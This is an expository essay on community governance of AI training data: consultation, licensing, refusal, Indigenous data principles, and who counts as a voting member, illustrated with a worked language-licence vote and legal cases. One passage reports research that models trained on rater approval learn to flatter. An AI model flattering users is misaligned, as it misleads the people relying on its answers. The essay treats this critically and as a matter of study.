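# Membership, representation and dissent in communities that govern AI training

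## What it means for a community to govern AI training

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it responds to a user's input. Training adjusts these numbers using data, human judgements or written principles. Usually a few people inside a company choose what goes into training. Language groups, disability organisations, Indigenous peoples and authors increasingly claim a say in that choice, either because the material comes from them or because the model's output will affect them.

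A community here is a group of people whom others treat as one party to a decision about AI training, despite their differences. Māori speakers in New Zealand are a well-known example. Over ten days in 2018, they recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language, te reo Māori, enough to build speech recognition and spell-checking tools. They then kept the recordings from companies, arguing that people with no connection to the language should not shape its future. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes the Māori community as a single actor in these events. It does not discuss how many speakers agreed or who decided for the others, questions that become hard to avoid once a community has real power over training.

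### Where a community can affect training

Data is the most familiar part of training for a community to govern. Many of a model's strengths and weaknesses come from the texts, images and recordings used to train it, and Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that a few decision-makers usually devise how to collect and select them. A community can supply material, attach terms to it or withhold it. How much influence this gives the community depends on who already has a copy. The Māori recordings were new and held by Māori, whereas a novelist whose books already circulate in scraped datasets has much less to withhold.

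The developer usually adds human judgements later, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank several answers to the same prompt, and the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority rule. A second model, the reward model, learns from the combined rankings to score any answer. The developer then adjusts the main model so that it tends to produce answers with high scores.

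What a community's members gain by serving as annotators depends on what their rankings are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own opinions to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers can overrule them at will. They may supply evidence, for example about what a population finds offensive. Or they may hold authority, like a small legislature whose rulings give the developer a reason to act even where the developer disagrees. Annotators govern only in the third role. A disability organisation whose members label images as demeaning is giving evidence, unless the developer has bound itself to follow the labels. Someone also has to choose how to combine the rankings, because a plain majority count trains the model on the majority's view even if a minority of annotators see things very differently.

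In constitutional AI, the developer writes a document, the "constitution", setting out the values the model should follow. The model learns first from answers revised against excerpts of the document, and then from automated feedback that applies the document in place of human rankings. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, value the method because people can read, cite and dispute a document, but not values implicit in thousands of rankings. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about a thousand Americans to contribute principles to a constitution, and researchers trained a model on the result. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, reports that about half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and that the model trained on it showed less bias on nine social dimensions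 while doing equally well on language and reasoning tasks.

Bachmann and colleagues add other decisions that a wider group could share, starting with whether to build the system at all and including what it should optimise.

People may have a claim to take part because developers use their data, because the model's output affects them, or because someone asks them for their values, and these reasons can apply to different people. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) reports that two disability experts reviewed generated images for 662 prompts and found higher defect rates for dwarfism and for blindness and low vision. A demeaning picture of someone with dwarfism affects people with the condition generally, including those who have never joined an organisation or sat for a photograph, but a training set of photographs involves only the people who appear in it or made it. A developer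 who consults the contributors of data may therefore miss most of the people whom the model will affect, and one who surveys the general public may reach few people in either group.

### Four powers

A community may have a right to consultation, a power to set conditions, a power to refuse, or control of the project itself.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) is a clear example of consultation. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked candidate answers to prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and found that they agreed about 80% of the time. Its researchers turned some of the disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, the company adopted some, deferred some and set others aside. OpenAI did not check its final proposals with the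 participants, who had no vote at any stage.

Most participation in AI is consultation. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, cites a review of 80 participatory projects, the vast majority of which consulted communities on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. Consultation can be useful, but input that nobody has to act on serves a different purpose from a binding decision. For this reason Beltoft and colleagues, borrowing from Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of citizen participation, insist that anyone who proposes a participatory scheme should state how much power it hands over.

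A community with the power to set conditions usually does so through a licence. Choksi and colleagues worked with three organisations that represent people with dwarfism or vision impairments, each of which curated 400 annotated photographs for AI training. The organisations adapted clauses from Creative Commons, a family of standard licences, to state permitted uses, restrictions on particular sectors, safeguarding requirements and commitments to respectful representation. They still worried about monitoring and enforcement, and a condition has little effect if nobody can detect a breach. The project had also asked each organisation, under a paid contract, to release its finished dataset openly, so only the terms of release were open to discussion.

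A community's refusal is more powerful when it comes before its data is copied. Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station, turned down corporate offers to buy its Māori recordings and wrote its own licence to govern their use. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project prohibits unauthorised data mining, but it had to demand that AI repositories delete data improperly extracted from it. *IKTRACE* (Azin, Caudill and colleagues, 2026) cites both as examples of Indigenous control, but a demand for deletion works only if whoever already holds the copy complies.

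Finally, a community can run the project itself. Masakhane, an online community of more than 400 people from over 20 countries, built machine translation for African languages with speakers of those languages as data collectors, evaluators and model builders. Members voted on public meeting agendas, and the work produced 46 translation benchmarks covering 39 African languages. But Birhane and colleagues warn that companies with far more computing power could profit from the shared results without supporting the people who did the work. So holding one of these powers does not guarantee holding the lesser ones, since a community can control every step of its own project and still have little means to refuse what others do with the product.

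### Why individual consent falls short

An alternative to community governance is to ask each person individually. Privacy law in Europe and elsewhere relies heavily on this approach, known as notice and consent, in which a company tells users what it will do with their data and asks them to agree. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Clicks to Consensus* that notice and consent fails for reasons that better pop-up notices will not address.

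Data about one person also reveals information about others. Anouk Ruhaak, in an essay for the Mozilla Foundation, imagines a group of patients with a particular cancer. If half of them share their records for research, it becomes relatively easy to infer information about the other half, who did not agree to share theirs. If the cancer is genetic, the patients' relatives have a stake too. Similarly, speakers who contribute a few hundred hours of recordings make possible a tool that imitates or transcribes everyone who speaks the language, so in effect they decide for those who did not contribute.

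Harms also fall on groups. Choksi and colleagues mention people who used image generators to invent influencers with Down's syndrome and sell sexual content under the influencers' names. Because these influencers do not exist, it is hard to see whose individual refusal would have protected people with Down's syndrome.

It is also impractical to inform everybody. Few people read consent notices, and some cannot because they are children, have an intellectual disability or do not know the language. A notice covers what a company plans when it collects data, but developers often train models on data that people gave years earlier for another purpose and whose origin is now hard to trace.

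The alternative to individual consent is collective consent, which a group gives through its own procedure and which binds the group without every member agreeing. Kyi and colleagues would entrust it to assemblies of randomly selected people, but their proposal is speculative design and has not yet been tried. The case against individual consent is stronger than the case for any particular replacement. It shows that one patient's consent exposes other patients, but a group's consent also exposes the patients who would have refused. Ruhaak would therefore let individuals make some decisions, such as who gets their phone number, have the law forbid some uses of data, and use collective consent for the cases in between.

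### The CARE principles

Indigenous peoples have produced some of the most developed work on collective control of data. According to the Global Indigenous Data Alliance, participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted the CARE principles in November 2018. The alliance published them the following year. The principles respond to the open-data movement, whose FAIR standard (findable, accessible, interoperable, reusable) covers how easily data can be shared but not who benefits from the sharing.

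The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (2019) has four parts. Collective benefit means Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and share fairly in any value it creates. Authority to control means others must recognise Indigenous peoples' rights in the data and their power to govern it. Responsibility means those who work with the data must show how its use supports Indigenous self-determination. Ethics means Indigenous rights and wellbeing come first at every stage of the data's life, including future uses. The principles cover all kinds of Indigenous data and do not mention AI training, but Azin and colleagues, among others, now apply them to it.

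Authority to control matters most for governance. The text assigns this authority to "Indigenous Peoples and governing bodies" but does not specify which body exercises it, or what happens if a tribal council and the people whose voices are on the recordings disagree. It also recognises both collective and individual rights to free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Under this standard, Indigenous peoples agree to or refuse projects in advance and with full information. The text has no rule for cases in which a people agrees and one of its members refuses.

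The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) describes the CARE principles as high-level guidance and a minimum standard, and asks users to prioritize a local community's own rules where they exist. This is sensible advice for outsiders, since a software company should not choose a tribe's decision-makers, but it does not settle who decides within the community.

### Authority without agreement

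A group can have authority over a decision even when its members disagree about it. In a parliament, for example, opposition members vote against a tax and still pay it when it passes. Coyne describes authority as a power to settle disputes without claiming to have found the correct answer, which gives even those who disagree a reason to comply. A group can also agree with a decision without having authority over it. OpenAI's participants sided with the Model Spec in four cases out of five but had no power to change it.

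If a language community has decided against licensing its recordings, a speaker who thinks the decision is foolish cannot license the whole collection privately, and a developer may not seek out such a speaker. Enthusiasm from a focus group is not permission either. But the community's authority to decide does not show its members that it decided fairly.

Most of what researchers know about how groups govern themselves comes from outside AI and applies to AI training by analogy. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied irrigation systems, fisheries and forests that their users had managed for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. She found that long-lived arrangements tended to have clear boundaries around who was entitled to use the resource, rules that most of the people affected could help to change, and quick, cheap ways of resolving conflicts. *Commons-Governed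 Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies Ostrom's findings to data and models. The analogy is imperfect, because copying a recording does not use it up as catching a fish does. The scarce resource is the labour of curating the data, hosting it and defending its licence.

Any arrangement for governing training has to settle who belongs to the community. This raises the boundary problem, which is that a group cannot vote on its own membership until someone has decided who may vote. The arrangement also has to deal with unequal influence, since gender, age and ethnicity affect who takes part and whose views carry weight. Someone must speak or sign for the rest. In the project that Choksi and colleagues describe, a single project lead in each organisation made all final decisions about the dataset, and two of the three leads were themselves members of the disability community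 concerned. The group also needs a decision rule, which sets how much support a proposal needs and how that support must be spread across the group. Finally, it has to decide whether members who are overruled, and any subgroup that the decision exposes to more harm than the others, can appeal, keep their own material out, or leave.

### Whether alignment should be democratic at all

Some critics doubt that exercises of this kind can confer legitimacy. In 2022, before the large AI companies had taken up public consultation, Birhane and colleagues argued that participation convened by private actors cannot replace democratic politics, because participants in a company's workshop, unlike citizens, have neither rights in the process nor decision-makers who answer to them. Abiri similarly finds the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 thoughtful and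 transparent, but holds that publishing it does not make the company accountable to the people it affects. Abiri also notes that the document does not mention the public constitution of 2023. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that public authorship helps only where representation is credible, the proceedings are open to review, and the institution in charge must either adopt what the public proposes or justify departing from it.

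A more radical objection is that people's preferences are the wrong thing to train on. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, observe that raters reward agreement more reliably than correction, so models trained for approval learn to flatter. They would set minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that no group's values may override, and allow pluralism in matters such as language, convention and legitimate trade-offs between values. This objection does not apply to much of what communities ask for. A tribe that declines to license its recordings is not asking any model to state a falsehood, and neither are people with dwarfism who want pictures that resemble them. The objection would apply if a community wanted a model to repeat a claim that the evidence contradicts.

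Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, take a middle position. They argue that because reasonable people disagree about values, nobody can prove that a given set of constraints on an AI system is correct, but a democratic procedure could justify the constraints politically. They think the most promising argument for such a procedure is that it addresses coercion. For example, an assistant that refuses to buy meat imposes someone else's values on its user. But the procedure itself needs to be justified before anyone votes on it, and what everyone affected can agree on may be too little to guide a model. They favour combining expert judgement with public input. Beltoft and colleagues accept that the justification is circular but would go ahead anyway, because the alternative is to live with whatever norms the leading companies choose.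 In their simulations, a constitution stayed stable with half the citizens acting in bad faith, provided that people of good intent held three quarters of the seats on the deliberating body, which may be the hardest part to secure in practice.

Steingrüber and Baum add that an assistant does not coerce people who can easily switch to another one. An English speaker who dislikes one model's values can choose another model, but someone in a small community whose language has only one speech recogniser, built and governed by the community's own organisation, may have no alternative. That person therefore has more reason to ask how the organisation makes its decisions.

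## Who counts as a member

Suppose a company asks a small language community to license its archive of recordings for a speech model. The community's organisation plans a vote and must decide who gets a ballot. In the home villages, 5,000 people speak the main dialect, and 40% of them favour the licence. Another 1,000 villagers speak a minority dialect, and 10% of them favour it. Of the 4,000 speakers who live in the city, 70% are in favour. A further 3,000 people are descended from speakers but live elsewhere and do not speak the language, and 80% of them are in favour. The archive holds recordings of 300 of the speakers, and 60% of those 300 are in favour.

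| Who votes | Voters | In favour | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who speaks the language | 10,000 | 4,900 | 49% |
| Speakers and descendants | 13,000 | 7,300 | 56% |
| Village residents | 6,000 | 2,100 | 35% |
| The people recorded | 300 | 180 | 60% |

Each person's opinion is the same in every row. Under majority rule, whether the licence passes depends on who gets a vote, so whoever sets the membership rule more or less decides the result.

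### Why a vote cannot settle it

Letting people vote on the membership rule raises the boundary problem, because someone must first decide who can vote on it. If that decision should also be democratic, it needs its own electorate, which someone must also choose, and so on without end. The British lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956, "The people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people." The political scientist Frederick Whelan named the problem in a 1983 essay.

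The example shows that a preliminary vote on membership would achieve little, because whichever group was asked would vote to keep its existing membership. If the licence's opponents vote to exclude the descendants and its supporters vote to admit them, the 10,000 speakers would exclude them by 5,100 votes to 4,900, while the full group of 13,000 would admit them by 7,300 to 5,700.

Proposals for democratic control of AI also face the difficulty of deciding who counts as a member. Bachmann and colleagues accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others' at a given stage of development. They want the weights settled democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advisers, but someone would still have to decide who sits on the council.

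Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, thinks Whelan overstates this regress problem. Democracy can be an ideal for judging institutions or a practical method for making decisions, and the regress arises only if we use the method to define the ideal. No utilitarian thinks that the principle of maximising well-being should also determine what well-being is. Similarly, we can use a theory of interests and the facts about a decision's effects to work out whom it affects, without a vote. Arrhenius adds that the regress ends once everybody is included.

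This seems logically right, but it is less help to an organisation that has to hold a vote. People who disagree about the licence will probably also disagree about whether a descendant's attachment to an unspoken language is a relevant interest, and a theory can be correct even if no one has the authority to apply it. Still, the reply means we should ask for a reason behind a membership rule, since an endless series of prior votes cannot justify one. Philosophers have proposed several such reasons.

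### The people whom a decision affects

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian that what touches all must be approved by all. They trace its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1970 thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion available.

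Its appeal is clearest when a decision harms people who had no part in it. Arrhenius imagines the United States choosing between a nuclear test over Nevada, where the fallout would hurt Americans, and one near the border, where the wind would carry it into Mexico. American citizens choose the border in a referendum. The vote is free and equal, but it leaves out everyone who will fall ill. A vote among the 300 people in the archive has a milder version of the same defect, because it leaves out the other 9,700 speakers.

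It is hard to say whom a decision affects. Song (2012), in *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, sets out the philosopher Robert Goodin's 2007 argument that the answer is circular. Whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes, and that is what we were trying to determine. To avoid this circularity, Goodin includes everyone who might be affected by any possible outcome of any possible ballot. He accepts that this means including nearly everyone in the world.

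This is a practical problem for AI training, though it would be only a theoretical one for most village decisions. Suppose the licence allows the company to build only a spelling tool for the village school. The people with a stake are then the pupils, their families and perhaps a few teachers, so the electorate might number a few hundred. If the licence instead allows the company to add the recordings to a general model that it sells worldwide, other firms may adapt the model to related languages, employers may use it to replace interpreters, and a police force abroad may use it to transcribe migrants' telephone calls. Nobody knows at the time of the vote which of these will happen, and the terms on the ballot partly determine it, so the electorate for this broader licence has no obvious limit.

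Writers on participatory AI often adopt the principle without addressing this expansion. Bondi, Xu and colleagues argue in *Envisioning Communities* (2021) that the community an AI system will affect should judge whether the system does social good. This works when a project serves one district. Bachmann and colleagues count all affected people among an AI system's stakeholders, which they say will often mean the public at large. Under either definition, a model with users on every continent would have an electorate of billions, and the 10,000 speakers would be a tiny fraction of it. People who call for community control of training usually want a group like this to have a large say.

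Song doubts that counting only important interests, such as health, security and education, would shrink the electorate much, because a single powerful state's decisions affect the basic interests of a great many foreigners. The same is presumably true of a widely used model.

Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, challenges the basis of the principle. Having interests at stake entitles people to have those interests considered, but does not by itself entitle them to a vote. Job applicants have a large stake in an appointment, but nobody thinks they should sit on the selection committee. Employees of firms bidding for a government contract have no claim to help choose the winner. Miller also notes that a vote may do its holder little good. If most other speakers favoured the licence, the 1,000 dialect speakers would lose even if they could vote.

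A defender might reply that being considered is worth little when the people doing the considering can ignore the result. This fair worry suggests a more modest use for the principle. In the version Fung and Gray describe, if a decision damages the important interests of someone who has no influence over it, something may have gone wrong and deserves investigation. Influence can include a right to speak at the meeting, or a duty on the decision-makers to review what they are doing to outsiders, as well as a vote. The police example above calls more for a safeguard in the licence than for a worldwide referendum.

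### The people whom it binds

Before women had the vote, parliaments made laws that women had to obey. Under the all-subjected principle, people should have a say in a body's decisions if it can bind or coerce them, not merely if it affects them. The argument rests on personal autonomy. Coercion makes one person an instrument of another's will, so it needs a justification that the coerced person has some chance to contest. A vote also offers some protection against domination.

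This sounds narrower than the all-affected principle, but it also tends to expand to include more people. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argued in 2008 that a state's border controls coerce foreigners as well as citizens, and that the state therefore owes both a democratic justification. Song rejects the reply that foreigners can avoid the coercion by staying at home, because the threat of force applies to them whether or not they reach the border. Miller answers that only subjection that actually shapes a person's life should count. An American prosecutor could in theory enforce a drug trafficking law against a Norwegian, but that law does not shape the Norwegian's life.

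The terms of a recording licence bind the company. The community's decision to grant or refuse the licence also binds the speakers, though less strongly than a law does. If the community grants it, those of the 300 who voted no will still have their voices in the model. Support is 60% if we count only the people whose voices the organisation can hand over. If the regional hospital later requires patients to book appointments through the model, nearly every speaker will become subject to it in an important sense, though by the hospital's decision.

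Miller concedes that the principle is sometimes too strict. A residents' association that plants trees and repaints buildings coerces nobody, yet someone who lives on the street should be able to join. A language organisation is more like that association than like a parliament. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that subjection is best treated as one way of being affected, and that the principle must in any case be supplemented by the all-affected principle. That seems the better reading for AI training, since models mostly affect people without giving them orders.

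### Influence in proportion to stake

So far, this section has assumed that each person is either a member or not, and that every member has one vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey drop the second assumption in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010). They propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, meaning how much the decision affects their interests. Strong feelings alone don't give anyone extra votes. People with no stake have no vote, so the principle determines both who is a member and how much influence each member has.

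There are three arguments for giving more say to people with more at stake. The first is that equal votes show little respect for these people when others who hardly care can overrule them. The second is that people have more control over their own lives when they have more say in the matters that affect them most. The third is a theorem.

Let I<sub>i</sub>(x) measure how well option x serves person i's interests, and let f be an increasing function that flattens out, so that a given gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a choice between x and y, let person i's vote have weight |f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) − f(I<sub>i</sub>(y))|. If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, x wins exactly when the sum of f(I<sub>i</sub>(x)) over all voters exceeds the sum of f(I<sub>i</sub>(y)). This is because x wins when its supporters' total gain, measured by f, is larger than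 its opponents' total loss.

For instance, suppose 60 people would each gain one unit from a licence and 40 would each lose two. Ignoring the extra priority for the badly off, the licence would pass by 60 to 40 under one person, one vote, but fail by 80 to 60 under weighted voting. Because weighted voting ranks every option on a single scale, it also rules out cycles in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A.

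Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even if stakes could be measured this well, a vote would still be needed, because the weights record how much someone has at stake but not which outcome that person prefers. This is plausible for the minority dialect. An outsider could guess that a model trained mostly on the main dialect matters a good deal to speakers of the minority dialect, without knowing whether they would welcome or dread it.

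Measuring stakes is still the weak point. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to define stakes using a theory of social justice, but admit that they have no ready-made method. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, would leave social justice out and weigh votes only by how much a decision affects each person. They argue that the rich, with property everywhere, would not get the most votes, because a large sum of money need not be a strong interest and autonomy matters more to people who have little of it. They still accept that some rich people would sometimes have more influence than some poor ones. Weighting does not exclude outsiders either. Song points out that if an American trade decision affected the basic interests of many Latin Americans and only minor interests of many US citizens, the Latin Americans would deserve the larger say.

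The result of the licence vote depends heavily on how votes are weighted. If all speakers' votes count equally, the licence passes whenever a descendant's vote counts for more than one ninth of a speaker's. But if the organisation gives each descendant half a vote and each minority-dialect speaker two, because the model will misunderstand those speakers most often, support falls to 49.6% and the licence fails. Both schemes are defensible, so whoever sets the weights has as much power as whoever draws up the list of voters. An organisation that wants to use weights would do well to set them before anyone knows how the groups lean.

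A disability organisation may well have members who cannot vote for themselves, such as young children and some people with severe cognitive disabilities. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would let these people keep their share of power but have trustees exercise it, choosing whoever is most likely to judge their interests correctly. They doubt that parents are automatically the best judges of a child's long-term political interests.

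### The group's right to define itself

In 1942 the economist Joseph Schumpeter suggested leaving each people to define itself, instead of having outsiders look for the right principle. Song reports Dahl's objection that, by this standard, the American South was democratic while it kept Black citizens from voting, and so was Britain in the late eighteenth century, when one adult in twenty had the vote.

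Indigenous peoples have a better argument than Schumpeter's. Under Article 33 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, they have the right to determine their own identity or membership in accordance with their customs and traditions, and to choose the structure and members of their institutions by their own procedures. Governments had long decided who belonged to these peoples, and a government that owes land or services to a people has a reason to keep its numbers down. The declaration is good authority for saying that a developer should not choose the membership rule for a tribe whose recordings it wants, although it is not a treaty and does not bind AI companies. It does not cover novelists or people with dwarfism, who would need another argument for the same deference.

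A community's right to define its own membership still presupposes that the community is already defined. If the villagers and the descendants disagree about whether the descendants belong, each group can invoke that right. Abizadeh argues in *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) that theories that base power on a people's rule over itself need that people to have a boundary already, and that neither a shared culture nor democratic procedure can supply one. In practice, groups start from whatever they already have, such as a council or a tribal roll. Miller describes the general argument for keeping existing units, which is that any replacement would be just as arbitrary, and objects that people have often redrawn boundaries for the better.

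Miller suggests looking at more than the list of voters. A democratic body has a constituency (who votes), a domain (where and to whom its decisions apply) and a scope (which issues it may decide). When these do not match, we can fix the mismatch by changing any of them. Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, similarly holds that an ideal world would still limit what people may vote about, but not who may vote.

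Dividing the decision by dialect could help the language organisation, because changing what a vote covers can reverse its result as easily as changing who votes. Suppose the 1,000 minority-dialect speakers decide about recordings in their dialect and the other 9,000 speakers decide about the rest. Of those 9,000, 4,800 (53%) are in favour, so the main archive can go to the company without any descendants' votes, while the minority-dialect recordings presumably stay out. But somebody may still use the model on minority-dialect speakers, and it will probably serve them badly. The main-dialect villagers, 60% of whom oppose the licence, may also ask why they cannot decide about their own recordings.

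### Tests a clerk can apply

These principles are not enough to decide whether a particular person can vote. The organisation also needs a test for membership, and each of the usual tests favours some people over others.

The least demanding test of membership is self-identification, under which people belong if they say they do. It spares members an inspection of their ancestry, but it also admits people who claim membership only to receive a licence payment. Many rules therefore add recognition by others. Performance Standard 7 (2012) of the IFC, the World Bank Group's lender to private companies, combines the two. Its fifth paragraph describes Indigenous peoples as distinct social and cultural groups that have four characteristics "in varying degrees". The first is self-identification as members of a distinct Indigenous group, together with recognition of this identity by others. The other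 three are collective attachment to a territory, customary institutions separate from those of mainstream society, and a distinct language or dialect.

The paragraph identifies peoples, so an organisation that used it to sort individuals would be applying it beyond its scope. It also does not define who the "others" are, and elders, neighbours and civil servants may recognise different people. In doubtful cases the IFC may require the borrowing company to consult competent professionals about whether a group qualifies, so an expert hired by the company may in effect decide.

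Descent, or a register based on it, produces a definite list. In the example it would admit 3,000 people who cannot speak the language, and it might leave out fluent speakers who married into the village. Residence is easy to check, and counting only residents lowers support to 35%. It suits decisions about a village, but it excludes people who left to find work or whom a government moved. The IFC's standard makes some allowance for this, as it may also cover groups that lost their attachment to a territory within their members' lifetimes through forced removal, resettlement or the absorption of their land into a city.

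Language use is the criterion that most closely matches what a speech model does, since the model will transcribe or imitate the people who speak the language. The organisation would have to decide how fluent members must be. It would also have to answer descendants who don't speak the language, and their complaint may be strong. If schools punished their grandparents for speaking it, a language test takes away their vote because of an injury the whole community suffered. They may also have the most to gain from a tool that teaches the language.

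Defining members as the people who contributed data suits a developer best, because their names are already on file. Courts can use a similar test. In the copyright case *Bartz v. Anthropic*, membership of the authors' class depended on holding rights in listed books. But contributors are rarely typical. If the 300 contributors had mirrored the speakers as a whole, about 147 of them would favour the licence, whereas 180 do. People who agree to be recorded for a language project probably think better of such projects than their neighbours do. Ruhaak, quoted in P2P Foundation's *Collective Consent*, argues that the group should consist of the people the decision affects and nobody else, with a representative for those who cannot take part because, for example, they have not been born. A list of contributors does not match the group of people affected, and it provides no representative for those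 who cannot take part.

Ostrom's first design principle is that both a resource and its users should have clearly defined boundaries. By analogy, a community that governs training data needs a list of recordings as well as a list of people. An organisation that has settled its membership still needs to decide, for example, whether old radio broadcasts belong to the archive. Clear boundaries can still be unfair if they exclude people who should be members.

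For a speech model, language use seems the best main test of membership, with the descendants given a hearing and perhaps a fractional vote. A community deciding about photographs, medical records or sacred songs would have reason to choose a different test. The arguments above don't require a single membership rule for every decision, though having one is convenient.

### Who controls the register

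Someone has to keep the membership list and rule on doubtful cases. People whom the list-keeper leaves out cannot vote to change the rule that denies them a vote. Two cases about women, neither of which concerned data, show the harm this can do and why outside correction is also hard to trust.

Julia Martinez belonged to the Santa Clara Pueblo in New Mexico and married a Navajo man in 1941. A 1939 Pueblo ordinance granted membership to the children of men who married outsiders, but not to the children of women who did. Her children grew up on the reservation and spoke Tewa, the Pueblo's language, but they could not vote in Pueblo elections and had no right to stay in the family home after their mother's death. Martinez and one of her daughters sued under the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968, which forbids tribal governments to deny people equal protection of the laws.

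In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), the US Supreme Court ruled against Julia Martinez and her daughter without deciding whether the Pueblo's membership ordinance was discriminatory. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote for the Court that the tribe had sovereign immunity and that Congress had not authorised civil suits of this kind in federal court. He said Congress had wanted to protect both individuals and tribal self-government, and that federal judges who rewrote membership rules could damage a tribe's ability to survive as a distinct people. Justice Byron White, the only dissenter, thought this left the right to equal protection without a remedy. The Pueblo's council held both legislative and judicial power, so Martinez would have had to bring her complaint to the same body she was complaining about.

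Sandra Lovelace, a Maliseet woman from New Brunswick, lost her legal status as an Indian when she married a non-Indian in 1970, though a man who married a non-Indian woman kept his. After the marriage ended, she had no right to live on the Tobique reserve, where she had grown up. She complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in *Lovelace v. Canada* (1981) that Canada had violated Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. That article protects a minority member's right to enjoy the group's culture and language with its other members, and Lovelace could find such a community only on the reserve. The committee accepted that a state may limit residence on a reserve to protect a people, but it required a reasonable and objective justification and found none for excluding her.

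The court deferred in the first case and the committee reviewed the rule in the second, but the two rules had different sources. Martinez challenged a rule made by her own Pueblo, while Lovelace challenged one that the Canadian Parliament had put in the Indian Act. The committee was correcting a state that had defined an Indigenous people's membership from outside. *Lovelace* therefore supports both camps, because an international body gave a woman a hearing that she could not get at home, and a government had caused the injury. In 1985 Parliament repealed the rule, restored status to many of the women who had lost it, and let bands take control of their own membership lists.

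One argument against outside review is that a judge may not understand what a kinship rule does. Another appeals to tradition, but tradition does not always favour the current rule. Before 1939, the Santa Clara Pueblo dealt with the children of mixed marriages case by case. The argument for review is that internal democracy cannot correct a fault in who is allowed to vote. Article 33 also does not give a people complete freedom over membership, because Article 44 guarantees all the rights in the same declaration equally to Indigenous men and women. A limited form of review, like the committee's demand for a reasonable justification, seems to answer most of both concerns, because the reviewer asks the group for its reasons but lets the group write the rule.

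Being left out of a decision about training data is usually less serious than losing a home, and such decisions leave more room for compromise. Martinez's children did not qualify for the register, but they would have passed tests of residence and language. If a company had wanted to build a Tewa speech model and asked only enrolled members, it would have missed people who spoke the language every day. A tribe can let such people vote on a recording licence without making them citizens, and a developer can ask which speakers had no vote before it signs.

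## Unequal influence inside the community

A community can give each member one vote and still leave most of them with little influence. Often the same few people draft the proposals, understand the licence, keep the database password and have time for meetings. Two studies from 2026 describe this in groups that collect data for AI training. Most of the other evidence is by analogy, from political parties, wikis and welfare programmes.

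### Families, committees and passwords

Choksi and colleagues interviewed the project lead at each of three disability organisations for about 90 minutes before helping the organisations write licences. They asked how each organisation made decisions, shared members' data and dealt with conflict. The lead at a large American organisation for people with dwarfism gave the fullest account of internal politics.

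On paper, this organisation is democratic. Its elected board follows Robert's Rules of Order, a standard American manual for running meetings, and decides by majority. The board rules on serious matters, such as whether outsiders may survey the members or whether to join a major external project. Elections also make a difference. The lead described "eras of change" in which new leaders shifted the organisation's priorities but kept its rules.

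Other kinds of influence don't depend on elections. Members whose families have belonged for generations "pull extra weight", and the lead called them "legacies". The committee that runs the national conference fills its seats by "who knows who". The board signs off on the conference, but the committee controls the programme from day to day. The committee also moved registration to an independent website, where the board cannot access the data. The board and staff replied that they are "legally bound" to the organisation and should therefore have clearer control of the data. They have struggled to get it, partly because it is hard to give orders to volunteers.

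Voters can carry out a decision about data on their own only if they can access the data. This board, for example, would need the committee's help to delete old attendance records or to ask everyone who had attended a conference for photographs.

How the organisation handled one dispute also affects who speaks up. When it declared support for Black Lives Matter, some members objected on social media or by email. The organisation handled a few formal complaints, put some members on probation and stopped selling products from a company that made accessibility goods. About five years later, some of those members were only beginning to return. The lead said the penalties depended on people's behaviour, but Choksi and colleagues do not report what the members had said, so the organisation may have been punishing abuse, disagreement or both. The researchers found that such experiences affect how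 openly leaders discuss sensitive subjects with members, including the use of members' data for AI, and subjects that leaders avoid never reach a vote.

Legal knowledge was another source of influence. All three leads attended a 90-minute webinar on copyright and data licensing, then worked through a licence-building worksheet with a researcher. The lead at a Kenyan organisation for people with visual impairments struggled to distinguish copying, sharing, remixing and modifying, and another found the Creative Commons options the hardest part. The researchers had already limited the starting options to two licences, one that gives up all rights and one that requires credit and makes users share adapted versions on the same terms. All three leads chose the second and added their own clauses. They said afterwards that they understood data governance better, and this knowledge put them further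 ahead of members who had not attended. The lead at the dwarfism organisation worried about the responsibility and did not want to "lead my community astray".

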